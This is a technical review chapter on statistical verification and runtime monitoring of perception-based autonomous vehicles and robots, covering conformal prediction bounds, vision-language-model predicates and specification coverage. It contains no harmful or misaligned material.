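A safety proof for a whole run requires every estimate in the run to stay within its error bound. The simplest approach is to calculate a bound for each time step and divide the failure budget among the steps. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so a budget of 1 per cent over 100 steps leaves 0.01 per cent for each. By the formula above, this takes at least $1/0.0001-1=9{,}999$ calibration runs. With exactly 9,999 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error at that step in any of the runs.

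The union bound is valid however the errors depend on each other, but when they occur together it overstates the failure rate, so a given guarantee requires more data than necessary. If each of 100 error bounds fails in 0.01 per cent of runs, the union bound allows for failures in up to 1 per cent of runs. But if a dirty lens makes all 100 fail in the same runs, only 0.01 per cent of runs are affected.

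A trajectory-wide bound treats each run as a single sample. Engineers record the largest error in each run and rank these values. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. With this method, 99 runs are enough for a finite bound with a 1 per cent failure rate.

The disadvantage is that one difficult moment sets the bound for the entire run. If the error reaches 2 metres in a bend and stays below 0.2 metres elsewhere, the bound is 2 metres everywhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) compares its approach with a remedy by Cleaveland and colleagues, which multiplies the error at each time step by a weight before taking the maximum. With a weight of 0.1 in the bend and 1 elsewhere, a calibrated limit of 0.2 metres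 on the weighted error allows an error of 2 metres in the bend and 0.2 metres elsewhere.

### Bounds that depend on the vehicle's state

Weights by time work poorly if one car reaches the bend after three seconds and another after five. Geng and colleagues therefore make the bound depend on the vehicle's state, such as its position:

1. They divide the possible states into regions and share the failure budget among them. With five regions, a budget of 5 per cent could give each region 1 per cent.
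2. For each region, they record the largest error in each calibration run while the vehicle was in that region, and calculate a conformal bound from these values.
3. They put the bounds into a reachability analysis, which assumes at every step that the estimate may be wrong by up to the bound for the vehicle's current region.

The union bound now adds failure probabilities over two to nine regions instead of 50 to 90 time steps. As long as all the regional bounds hold, the vehicle cannot leave the computed sets. If the total failure probability is limited to 5 per cent, at least 95 per cent of runs therefore stay inside them from start to finish.

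A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far, chooses where to draw the borders. It favours tight bounds in regions that the vehicle visits often and early in the run, because early uncertainty grows over the later steps. The algorithm uses different runs from those that set the final bounds. Otherwise the borders would be fitted to the calibration runs, and a new run would no longer be exchangeable with them.

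The borders make the reachability analysis slower. When the set of possible states crosses a border, the analysis must follow each part separately with its own error bound, and these branches can multiply at every step. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches. If there are more, the algorithm groups branches whose centres are close together and replaces each group with one set that encloses them all. Merging is safe because it never removes a reachable state, but it can add states the vehicle could never reach.

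Geng and colleagues first tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image. They trained it on images with different levels of contrast, then blurred the images in all 4,000 simulated runs. The bounds, which had a target of 95 per cent, remained valid because the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs.

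| Bounds | Total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps | Test runs within the bounds (%) | Verification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1 | 116 |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4 | 107 |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2 | 256 |
| Weighted by time (best result) | 5.51 | 94.2 | 48 |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21 per cent narrower than with the best time-based bounds, but verification took five times as long. With two regions, the sets were much wider than with time-based bounds. The 94.2 per cent in the last row is consistent with the guarantee, since a particular calibration set can fall slightly short of the average.

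The second test used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The improvement was small. With nine regions, the reachable sets covered 2.456 square metres in total and stayed 20.95 centimetres from the wall, compared with 2.469 square metres and 19.82 centimetres for the time-based bounds with the smallest area. The regional bounds held in 97.5 per cent of test runs, more than the 95 per cent required, probably because the union bound over nine regions is conservative.

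Merging branches mattered more in this test. The car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the analysis has to branch whenever both are possible.

| Maximum branches | Total area (m²) | Smallest distance to the wall (cm) | Verification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.89 | 8.99 | 49 |
| 50 | 3.06 | 19.92 | 74 |
| 100 | 2.61 | 20.95 | 109 |
| 300 | 2.46 | 20.95 | 213 |
| 500 | 2.45 | 20.95 | 336 |

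Allowing more than 100 branches did not increase the distance to the wall. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the number of branches reaches the limit.

Engineers could also skip the error bounds and count failures of the whole system. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), a test of $N$ independent runs with $k$ failures gives a Beta$(N-k,\,k+1)$ distribution for the probability that a run is safe. After 2,000 runs without a failure, engineers could be 95 per cent sure that at least 99.85 per cent of runs are safe. That is much stronger than Geng and colleagues' figure of 95 per cent, which also took 2,000 runs for calibration. But with reachable sets, one calculation covers every requirement on the car's position at every step. Both guarantees apply only to the controller that produced the runs, because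 a different controller would take the car through different states.

### Margins around detected objects

Every distance estimate has an error that engineers can rank, but an object detector may give no estimate at all. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with railway signals. They collected 3,414 images from videos filmed in train cabs on 41 French lines and tested three detectors that had not been trained on railway images.

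They first calculated a margin to add to every predicted box so that it would contain the whole signal 90 per cent of the time. Each box's score is the greatest distance the real signal extends beyond it on any side. For the DiffusionDet detector, the enlarged boxes contained 92 per cent of the signals and were about one and a half times as long and wide as the originals.

This guarantee covers only signals that the detector found. A second detector, YOLOv5m, needed smaller margins on average but found far fewer signals. The researchers therefore tried to guarantee that the enlarged boxes would contain, on average, 90 per cent of all the signals in an image. No margin could achieve this for two of the three detectors, because there is nothing to enlarge when a detector draws no box in an image. After further training on railway images, YOLOv5m met the target, but only with boxes enlarged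 to about 13 times their original height and width.

The later method by Andéol and colleagues, SeqCRC, also adjusts the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. It relies on conformal risk control, which limits an average loss, such as the share of objects missed, instead of the chance of a yes-or-no failure. If $\bar L(\tau)$ is the average share missed in $n$ calibration images at threshold $\tau$, the method picks the highest threshold for which

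$$\frac{n\,\bar L(\tau)+1}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha$$

The added 1 represents the new image, as if the detector had missed every object in it. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 5 per cent, the detector may miss at most 4.04 per cent of the objects in the calibration images.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on how engineers define the loss. One of SeqCRC's definitions considers only whether there are as many boxes as real objects and leaves their position to a later step. None of its guarantees limits the number of ghost objects. A detector that reports objects everywhere can meet a strict limit on missed detections, but a car could not drive with it. In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues thought conformal prediction alone was unlikely to reduce the risk enough for real use.

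### "99 per cent of runs" and "99 per cent of runs in this fog"

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 runs, of which 1 per cent are in fog, and that fog always makes the error exceed its bound.

| Conditions | Runs | Runs within the bound | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Fog | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99 |

A conformal bound can hold in 99 per cent of runs, as guaranteed, and still fail in every run in fog, because the guarantee limits the overall failure rate but not how the failures are distributed. Fog also lasts for hours and affects many cars at once, so the failures may all happen on the same morning.

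Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect on photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. They used an unmodified YOLOv8 detector and set a limit of 20 per cent on missed objects. With one threshold calibrated on all the weather together, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. It exceeded the limit in fog in 98 per cent of 200 random divisions of the images. A separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the share of missed objects between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 ghost objects per image.

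On night images from Berkeley DeepDrive, a detector with a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects. Recalibrating the threshold on night images brought the share of missed objects back to 20 per cent or less, but the detector then reported 43 to 117 objects that were not there in every image.

A guarantee that covers 99 per cent of runs in fog also needs calibration data from at least 99 runs in fog. If only one run in 100 is in fog, the fleet would have to make about 9,900 runs to collect them. Dividing the fog runs further, by density, road or time of day, leaves less data for each group. Andéol and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions. The car must also identify which group it is in, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish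 fog from other conditions.

### Allowing for distribution shift

If conditions change between calibration and use, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the size of the change. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, a failure rate of 1 per cent can rise to at most 6 per cent. But Taylor and colleagues note that nobody knows the size of this change in practice.

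One correction gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the new conditions. If fog makes up 1 per cent of the calibration runs but 20 per cent of the runs in use, each calibration run in fog counts 20 times and each clear run about 0.8 times. This cannot work if the calibration data contain no fog. According to *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026), the right weights are rarely known and have to be estimated, so its method allows for a range of possible weights.

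*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman et al., 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, a network that generates data, to represent changed environments. The method then widens the bounds to allow for differences between generated and real data. It kept a simulated robot safe under several kinds of shift, but the guarantee still requires a limit on how unrealistic the generated data can be.

The bound itself can also cause a distribution shift. If a planner keeps more distance because its error bound has grown, other drivers react differently, and the old calibration runs are no longer representative. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with this by collecting new runs with the updated controller, recalculating the bounds, and repeating until the bounds settle.

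### Does the old model fit the new environment?

Another option is to keep the original guarantee and measure whether it still applies. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* with an interval Markov model. The Markov chains in the previous section used a single number for each probability, such as the chance that the detector reports a waiting pedestrian, whereas an interval model uses a range. For example, if a camera places a vehicle in the right part of the map in 180 of 200 images, the true rate could plausibly be between about 85 and 94 per cent, and the model includes all these values.

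The method then produces two probabilities:

- **The safety probability, $1-\beta$,** is about runs. A program selects the worst value in every range and calculates the smallest share of runs that would meet the requirement. This share is guaranteed only if the ranges contain the real system's probabilities.
- **The conformance probability, $1-\gamma$,** is about the model. The engineers collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is, given these data, that the real probabilities there lie within the old ranges.

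The result is a nested statement, such as "we are 78 per cent sure that at least 58 per cent of runs are safe". Collecting more data in the new environment can make the engineers more certain whether the model fits, but it does not make any run safer. To get a single figure for the safety of the next run, they can multiply the two percentages, which gives about 45 per cent.

These numbers come from a simulated agent that has to get within 2 units of a target using noisy estimates of its position. In four tests without any shift, every run succeeded, although the model's guarantee was only 58 per cent. The guarantee is low partly because the program assumes the worst value in every range at once. The conformance probability was between 65 and 78 per cent.

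Peper and colleagues then shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units in ten further tests. The share of successful runs fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the conformance probability was zero in every test. These shifts are larger than the 2 units of error the task allows, so they should be easy to detect. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the model still applied.

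The 78 per cent figure is also more optimistic than the theorem permits. The method calculates a separate conformance probability for each of 576 small areas, and Peper and colleagues report the median. But the theorem requires the model to fit in every area at once, and the probability of that is at most the value for the worst area. They chose the median because areas with little data gave very low values.

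The original ranges have a similar problem. They are supposed to contain all the real probabilities with 95 per cent confidence, but the published algorithm widens them to allow for the number of possible estimates in each area, not for the number of areas. With 576 areas, the chance that at least one range is wrong could be far higher than 5 per cent.

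## Can vision-language models and learned embeddings supply the missing predicates?

The bounds in the previous section apply to errors that engineers can measure, such as the distance between an estimated position and the true one. But many safety rules involve concepts that no single measurement captures. "Never drop the object before it is over the box" and "never drive onto a flooded road" are easy to write in temporal logic. To evaluate them, a monitor needs predicates that are true when the gripper is holding the object or the road is flooded, and a detector with a fixed list of classes may recognise neither condition.

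Engineers could train a new detector for each concept, but each one needs labelled data and makes its own errors. Researchers are therefore trying to build predicates from existing networks. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is usually similar for images with similar content. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and returns a written answer.

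### Predicates made from reference images

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define predicates with pictures. An engineer supplies one or more reference images of a concept, such as an object that the gripper has not grasped, and an encoder turns them into a set $Z$ of target embeddings. For each new image, with embedding $z_t$, the monitor calculates the distance to the nearest target:

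$$\delta(z_t)=\min_{z_g\in Z} d(z_t,z_g)$$

The predicate is true if the distance $\delta(z_t)$ is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, and its robustness value is $\varepsilon-\delta(z_t)$. The usual temporal operators connect such predicates over time.

In their example, the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.409.

| Frame | Distance to nearest reference image | Margin | "Not grasped" |
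|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 | true |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 | true |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 | true |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 | false |

The "always" operator takes the smallest margin, so the robustness value is −0.018 and the monitor raises an alarm. The gripper has indeed grasped the object in frame 15. But with a threshold of 0.43, all four margins would have been positive and the monitor would have raised no alarm.

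Kapoor and colleagues use labelled runs to set the threshold in one of two ways. The first is to pick the value with the best F1 score. The second is to take the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames labelled as showing the concept, and apply conformal prediction to those distances. If the failure rate is set to 10 per cent, then in at least 90 per cent of new runs from the same conditions, this second threshold correctly identifies every frame that shows the concept.

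This guarantee limits failures to recognise the concept, but not false recognitions. Whether the guarantee makes the monitor safer depends on the formula. A generous threshold causes extra alarms for "never near the obstacle" but hides violations of "always ungrasped", as the threshold of 0.43 would have done.

The method's accuracy varied widely between tasks:

| Robot task | F1, embedding predicates | F1, best alternative tested |
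|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Picking and placing (simulated) | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Five multi-step tasks (real robots) | 0.813 | 0.390 |

In the last row, the alternative was a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, while the encoder came from a model trained on the same collection of robot recordings. The average also covers a wide range of scores, from 0.968 for moving an object onto paper to 0.531 for a four-phase task, on which Qwen2-VL scored slightly higher.

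The worst result was for a predicate meant to recognise that the gripper had released an object. It found every real case, but only 16.2 per cent of its detections were correct, and it agreed with the ground truth in only 16.3 per cent of frames. These figures imply that it was evaluated as true in nearly every frame. An open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release, so a single image isn't enough to tell them apart. Temporal logic could take earlier frames into account by defining "released" as "open, after having held something".

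Kapoor and colleagues also report that the monitor identified the order of grasp and release correctly in every test episode. This is weak evidence, because they selected only episodes in which a release followed a grasp. Even a release predicate that is always true would pass once the monitor detects the grasp.

### One calibration for many formulas

Embedding Temporal Logic lets engineers add a concept by supplying a picture. Hoxha and colleagues' method fixes the list of concepts in advance but lets operators change the formulas without retraining the network.

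The network estimates robustness values directly from images for 70 building blocks. Each block applies "always" or "at some point" to one of seven predicates (such as the clearance in front) over one of five recent time windows. A user can combine the blocks with "and" and "or" in any way, and the monitor evaluates the result by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or".

Calibration bounds how far the network overestimates any block's margin, and the monitor subtracts this bound from every estimate. Suppose the estimated margins for two blocks are 2.0 and 1.5 metres, and the bound is 0.6. The true margins are at least 1.4 and 0.9, so the margin for satisfying both is at least 0.9. Minimums and maximums never enlarge an error, so one bound covers every formula and the engineers do not have to divide the failure budget among the blocks.

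A simpler network can estimate only the seven current values, with the monitor combining them over time. This approach can evaluate more kinds of formula, but the monitor must allow for the worst error at any moment in the window. In a simulated crossing, the error bound for the longest window was 2.25, compared with 0.56 when the network estimated the blocks directly.

The Waymo tests, which had a target of 90 per cent, used small bird's-eye views drawn from the dataset instead of camera frames, so they left out the step of locating objects in a street photograph.

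The guarantee also allowed the monitor to miss a large share of violations. Cars met one safety-critical requirement in 96 per cent of time steps, and the monitor certified 85 per cent of all steps as safe, including 32 per cent of the steps in which the car violated the requirement. Because violations were rare, these errors made up only 1.3 per cent of all steps, well within the 10 per cent allowed. For a formula that combined three such requirements, the monitor was too cautious. Cars satisfied the formula in 34 per cent of steps, but the monitor certified only 2.6 per cent.

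### Asking a vision-language model

Engineers can name a concept in a question to a vision-language model, so they need no reference image. *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models* (Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues, 2025) used such models to obtain the relations that scene-graph monitors had previously taken from a simulator. The models had to identify vehicles, people and bicycles in real street images and give each one's direction (left, ahead or right) and distance (one of three ranges).

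Existing models did poorly. The open model LLaVA 1.5 had an F1 score of 0.56 even when the researchers marked one object at a time and asked yes-or-no questions about it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.61. After further training on labelled driving scenes, LLaVA 1.5 reached 0.93. The marks came from the ground truth, and without them the trained model scored at most 0.74. A car would have to get the marks from its own detector, so the monitor would not check any pedestrian the detector missed.

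The researchers then used the trained model to check three rules on 199 recorded Waymo drives. Each rule requires the car to brake if it stays at or above a given speed for two time steps while something is within a given range.

| Range and speed | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms | No violation or alarm, car fast enough for the rule to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 m, 25 mph | 14 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
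| 25 to 40 m, 35 mph | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 to 60 m, 45 mph | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The monitors found 27 of the 34 violations and raised four false alarms in about 560 violation-free checks. In most of those checks, the car was too slow for the rule to apply, so a false alarm was impossible. False alarms were possible in only 27 of the violation-free checks, and the monitors raised them in 15 per cent of those.

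One missed violation involved a vehicle close to the 40-metre boundary, which the model placed in the wrong range. A yes-or-no answer has no margin, so nothing showed that this was a borderline case.

Delay is another obstacle. Toledo and colleagues list a query time of 5.42, with no unit, for the most accurate version. If this means seconds per image, a car at 20 metres per second would travel 108 metres before the answer arrived. They leave monitoring in a moving car to future work with smaller models.

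In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open models could classify 34,912 recorded situations from mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct answer depended mainly on the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. Across 96 combinations of model, sensor data and number of images, the highest accuracy was 73.4 per cent, while always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6 per cent. No combination recognised more than about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe situations (1.06 per cent).

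The question did not give the exact distance limits, so a model could detect that a person was very close and still answer "potentially unsafe", which would at least have been a warning. But with 32 images, Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate of the three models, recognised only 31 per cent of the potentially unsafe situations, or 50 per cent when it also received lidar and motion data. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones might do better but would probably take longer to answer.

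Models also performed poorly at judging planned paths. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew a car's planned path onto its camera image in the CARLA simulator and asked two models whether the path was safe. Of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds, Qwen3-VL flagged 4.6 per cent and Cosmos-Reason2 flagged 39.1 per cent. Yu and colleagues had better results with AI judges that compare a path with the driving model's own description of it. The judges flagged between 7 and 10 of 15 unsafe paths. That set contained no safe paths, so it could not measure false alarms, which were common in their other tests.

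### Drafting specifications with language models

Language models can also draft the formulas, which even experts find hard to write. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements written in ordinary English. The models also explained each formula in plain language, so people who can't read temporal logic could compare the explanation with the requirement. This helps only if the explanation matches the formula, but a model that misinterprets its own formula may repeat the requirement instead.

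Some checks do not depend on a language model. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that first tests whether a draft is grammatical. A program then checks whether it is satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible run would make it true. This rejects contradictions, but a wrong formula can still pass. Suppose the requirement is that whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the car must brake in the next step. The correct formula and a faulty draft might be

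$$\Box(\text{pedestrian}\Rightarrow\bigcirc\,\text{brake})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box(\text{pedestrian}\wedge\bigcirc\,\text{brake})$$

The faulty draft requires a pedestrian to be ahead at all times. It passes a grammar check, and it passes a satisfiability check because a run with a permanent pedestrian and constant braking satisfies it. The class-stability formula discussed earlier would also pass both checks, even though it wrongly requires an object to exist in every later frame.

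*NeuroNL2LTL* measures accuracy by testing whether a draft is equivalent to a reference formula. This test would catch the faulty draft, because only the correct formula is true on an empty road. Engineers who need a draft have no reference formula, but they can run the draft on recordings for which they know the right verdict. One recording of an empty road would reveal this mistake, but subtler mistakes need recordings of the specific situations in which the draft is wrong.

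*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, turns this practice into a general principle. It argues that foundation models (large pretrained models, including language and vision-language models) should serve as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". They may propose specifications, but engineers must check that each one is grammatical, consistently typed, satisfiable and traceable to the original requirement, and that it matches how the system actually behaves. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando likewise proposes using runtime verification to guard against language models' errors.

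Zheng and colleagues give the example of TARGET, a tool that turns traffic laws into driving tests. A language model translates each law into a small formal language, and a conventional program checks the translation before building the test scenario. Another tool, SAFE, starts from accident reports and sketches.

The agenda calls for independent checks "wherever correctness can be formally specified". This covers a draft formula, but not the claim that an image shows a flooded road, because nobody can formally specify what a flooded road looks like in pixels. For such cases, Zheng and colleagues want the perception system to report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, with a Simplex architecture as a backup. Both safeguards need a way to tell when the perception system is unreliable. According to the agenda, thresholds calibrated by testing can help but are not formal guarantees.

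### The regress objection

A monitor with learned predicates may therefore have the same weakness as the network it monitors. Laid out in steps, the objection is:

1. A monitor evaluates a formula through its predicates, so a wrong predicate can produce a wrong verdict.
2. Nobody can define a concept such as "flooded road" as a formula over pixels, so a learned network has to supply the predicate.
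3. That network can make mistakes in unfamiliar scenes without any sign of error, which was the reason for monitoring the original perception system.
4. The predicate therefore needs a monitor of its own.
5. That monitor has to recognise the same concept, so it needs another learned predicate.

The chain of monitors either never ends or ends with an unchecked network. Xie and colleagues' proof about stop signs has the same problem because it relies on a second network.

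Premise 2 does not apply to every concept. In some of the real-robot tests, Kapoor and colleagues took the ground truth for "holding" from the position of the gripper's fingers, which the robot measures directly. A monitor on that robot could use the same signal instead of an image. A flooded road is a harder case, because a car has no equally direct measurement of the water ahead.

Engineers can establish whether a predicate is reliable by measuring its error rate on labelled data, although premise 4 assumes that only another monitor can do this. The chain of monitors then ends with the people or the simulator that supplied the labels. Marques and colleagues, for example, trained a simple classifier on the vision-language model's internal values and set a separate threshold for dangerous paths, giving more weight to calibration scenes similar to the current one. With a target of 90 per cent,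 the monitor flagged 89.6 per cent of the collision-causing paths with Qwen3-VL and 88.4 per cent with Cosmos-Reason2.

Alarms also went off on 51.8 and 44.5 per cent of the safe paths. About three in four alarms were false, even though collisions were far more common in the test (one path in six) than in normal driving. Calibration also can't add information that a score lacks. When the researchers calibrated the models' own yes-or-no probabilities instead of training a classifier, the monitor flagged over 99 per cent of the dangerous paths but also at least 95 per cent of the safe ones. In Farooq and colleagues' tests, the InternVL model's confidence was often higher when its answers were wrong.

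The calibration and test scenes also came from different scenarios, so they were not exchangeable and the conformal guarantee did not strictly apply. The monitor still came close to its target, but only on three families of simulated scenarios. Calibration therefore answers the objection only for conditions like those in the labelled data.

Another reply is that the predicate does not have to be reliable in every scene if it fails in different scenes from the network it checks. To test this, we need to know how many of the driving system's own failures the monitor catches. Marques and colleagues' test measures this, because a driving system had planned the dangerous paths. Before calibration, Qwen3-VL missed 95 per cent of them. The driving system was also built on a vision-language model, so the two may have shared some weaknesses, but the test cannot show whether the misses came from shared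 weaknesses or from the general difficulty of the task.

A vision-language model's answer may be independent of the detector's errors, but it provides no evidence about the road if it isn't based on the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* tested 12 models on about 20,000 questions and found that they often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or on hints in the question, especially when the image was degraded or missing.

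Narrower questions have produced the best results. Ramdhan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label the weather and road surface in recorded drives, so that temporal-logic formulas could refer to them. Measured against human labels, the model's F1 score was 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for road surface. Both questions have only a few possible answers, and the answer rarely changes within a 15-second clip, so one image per clip was enough. People can also check the labels quickly. But if the sample contained few flooded roads, a high overall score for road surface is weak evidence that the model labels them correctly.

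Narrow questions also limit what a monitor can detect. In Toledo and colleagues' rules, "anything within 25 metres" means any vehicle, person or bicycle. If a fallen tree lay 20 metres ahead on an otherwise empty road, the predicate would be false even if the model answered every question correctly.

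## How much of the real world do the specifications cover?

The fallen tree would go unnoticed because no rule mentions it. Missing rules are one of four gaps between a specification and a safe drive. The others are misread predicates, assumptions that fail unnoticed, and rules that are satisfied even when the car is in danger.

### One example of each gap

**No rule covers the situation.** When a school bus stops with its stop sign extended, children may be about to cross, and in most of the United States drivers in both directions have to stop. A car with rules only about distances and lanes can pass the bus from the opposite direction without breaking any of them. Ramdhan and colleagues give this case as a reason for their work, since the NTSB is investigating a Waymo vehicle that passed such a bus.

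A correct rule can still give the wrong result if a model misreads one of its predicates. For example, a rule about stop signs on buses would depend on whether the sign is extended. Ramdhan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge this. It had trouble when the bus stood at right angles to the car, so the folded sign was visible, even after they reworded the question. In other clips, the sign was blurred or blended into the background, which could also make the rule's input wrong.

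**Braking can make the distance estimates wrong.** The program that builds scene graphs from camera images calculates distances by assuming that the camera always points at the same angle to the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres up, the road 30 metres ahead appears 2.9 degrees below the horizontal. If the car's nose dips by one degree under braking, the same spot appears only 1.9 degrees below where the program assumes the horizontal is, and the program calculates a distance of 46 metres. A rule about keeping 35 metres from the car ahead would then appear to hold even if that car were only 30 metres away. A better detector would not help, because the detector has already put the box in the right place.

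A car can satisfy a specification and still be unsafe. Under the emergency-brake requirement introduced at the beginning, a moving car must stay more than a distance $\Delta$ from every obstacle. A car that stops on a level crossing as a train approaches satisfies this requirement, because the formula constrains only moving cars.

Woodlief's 2025 dissertation, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, attributes much of the difficulty to perception's description of the scene, which may be inaccurate or leave out what a requirement refers to. Some requirements are also hard to formalise at all. Most coverage measures address only missing situations. They count the kinds of scene a dataset contains, which does little to show whether the rules for those scenes are right.

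### Counting conditions

The simplest measure takes each condition in the operational design domain, such as rain or a wet road, and counts how often it occurs in the data. Ramdhan and colleagues did this for two manoeuvres in 850 recorded drives from the Argoverse 2 dataset:

| Condition | Car following another | Cut-in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| All instances found | 1,304 | 55 |
| Sunny | 872 | 34 |
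| Cloudy | 422 | 20 |
| Hazy | 3 | 0 |
| Rain or snow | 0 | 0 |
| Wet road | 114 | 7 |
| Snowy or icy road | 0 | 0 |
| Other vehicle brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 65 | 3 |

Cut-ins, wet roads and hard braking each occur in the data, but they may not occur together. If wet roads and hard braking are unrelated, 55 cut-ins should include about $55\times\frac{7}{55}\times\frac{3}{55}\approx 0.4$ with both, so even a much larger dataset might contain only one or two. Argoverse 2 also has no school bus with its stop sign extended, so the researchers added seven dashcam clips from the internet.

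These counts depend on the same fallible predicates as a monitor does. Ramdhan and colleagues compared their method with rules applied to the dataset's own labels and maps. The method found 50 of 64 cut-ins, but only 18 when it used camera images alone. The camera-only version also reported that the car was following another within 30 metres in over 90 per cent of the drives where the labels showed it was not, so a coverage report based on that version would have greatly overstated the amount of car-following.

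### Counting combinations

Developers usually measure coverage for one condition at a time, or for two or three together, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026). They do this because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) considers 20 conditions with three possible values each, which give $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, more than any dataset will contain.

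The paper proposes requiring only that every combination of values for any $k$ conditions appears, for a small $k$ such as 2. There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 conditions and nine pairs of values for each choice, which makes 1,710 pairs. For $k=3$ the number is $1{,}140\times 27=30{,}780$ (the paper gives 10,260, apparently a slip). Each image covers 190 pairs at once, so the number of images needed can be far smaller than the number of pairs.

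Experts can also require more images of important combinations. Let $c$ be any possible combination of values for $k$ conditions, $n_c$ the number of images that show it and $w_c$ the number required. Then

$$\text{coverage}_k=\frac{\sum_c \min(n_c,\,w_c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Because of the minimum, a thousand extra images of sunny motorways add nothing. In the basic version, $w_c$ is the product of the individual values' weights, so if rain and an oncoming car each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images that show both.

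To test the idea, Cheng and colleagues used six conditions: the weather, whether the lane curves, the number of lanes, the car's own lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming one. They started with five images. A program repeatedly chose the combination that would add the most missing pairs, and a simulator drew it. Six new images were enough to cover all 69 possible pairs. A seventieth, driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, is impossible. But the six conditions allow 72 complete combinations, and 11 images can show at most 11 of them. Cheng and colleagues did not apply the measure to a real driving dataset or report whether the new images exposed any detector errors.

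Full coverage of pairs can also miss exactly the scene that matters, as these four tests show:

| Test | Weather | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | no |
| 2 | dry | night | yes |
| 3 | rain | day | yes |
| 4 | rain | night | no |

The tests cover every pair of values, including rain at night, rain with a pedestrian, and a pedestrian at night. But none has a pedestrian on a rainy night, so a detector that fails only when all three occur together passes every test. No value of $k$ makes the tests cover a condition that is missing from the list.

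### Coverage by scene graph

Lists of conditions describe a scene as a whole but give little information about how the road users are arranged. For example, two vehicles ahead of a car could be one behind the other in its lane, or side by side in two lanes. Scene graphs can represent this difference. *Towards Traffic Scene Description* (Zipfl and Zöllner, 2021) makes each road user a node and connects two of them according to whether their lanes follow one another, run side by side or cross. This makes recordings from different places comparable.

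Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) use such graphs in *S3C* to measure how well a dataset covers a test specification. In simulation, their measure was better than existing ones at separating classes of input that led to different failures. On public datasets, they found shortcomings as well as potential.

Mühlenstädt and Bause instead start from a library of typical situations drawn as small graphs, such as two vehicles in one lane and a third beside them. A program searches each recorded scene for these patterns and calculates the share of road users that belong to at least one. A scene with many unmatched vehicles points to a situation the library lacks. They applied this to Argoverse 2 and simulated traffic. They also trained a network to turn each graph into an embedding, so that unusual scenes stand out without anyone drawing a pattern for them.

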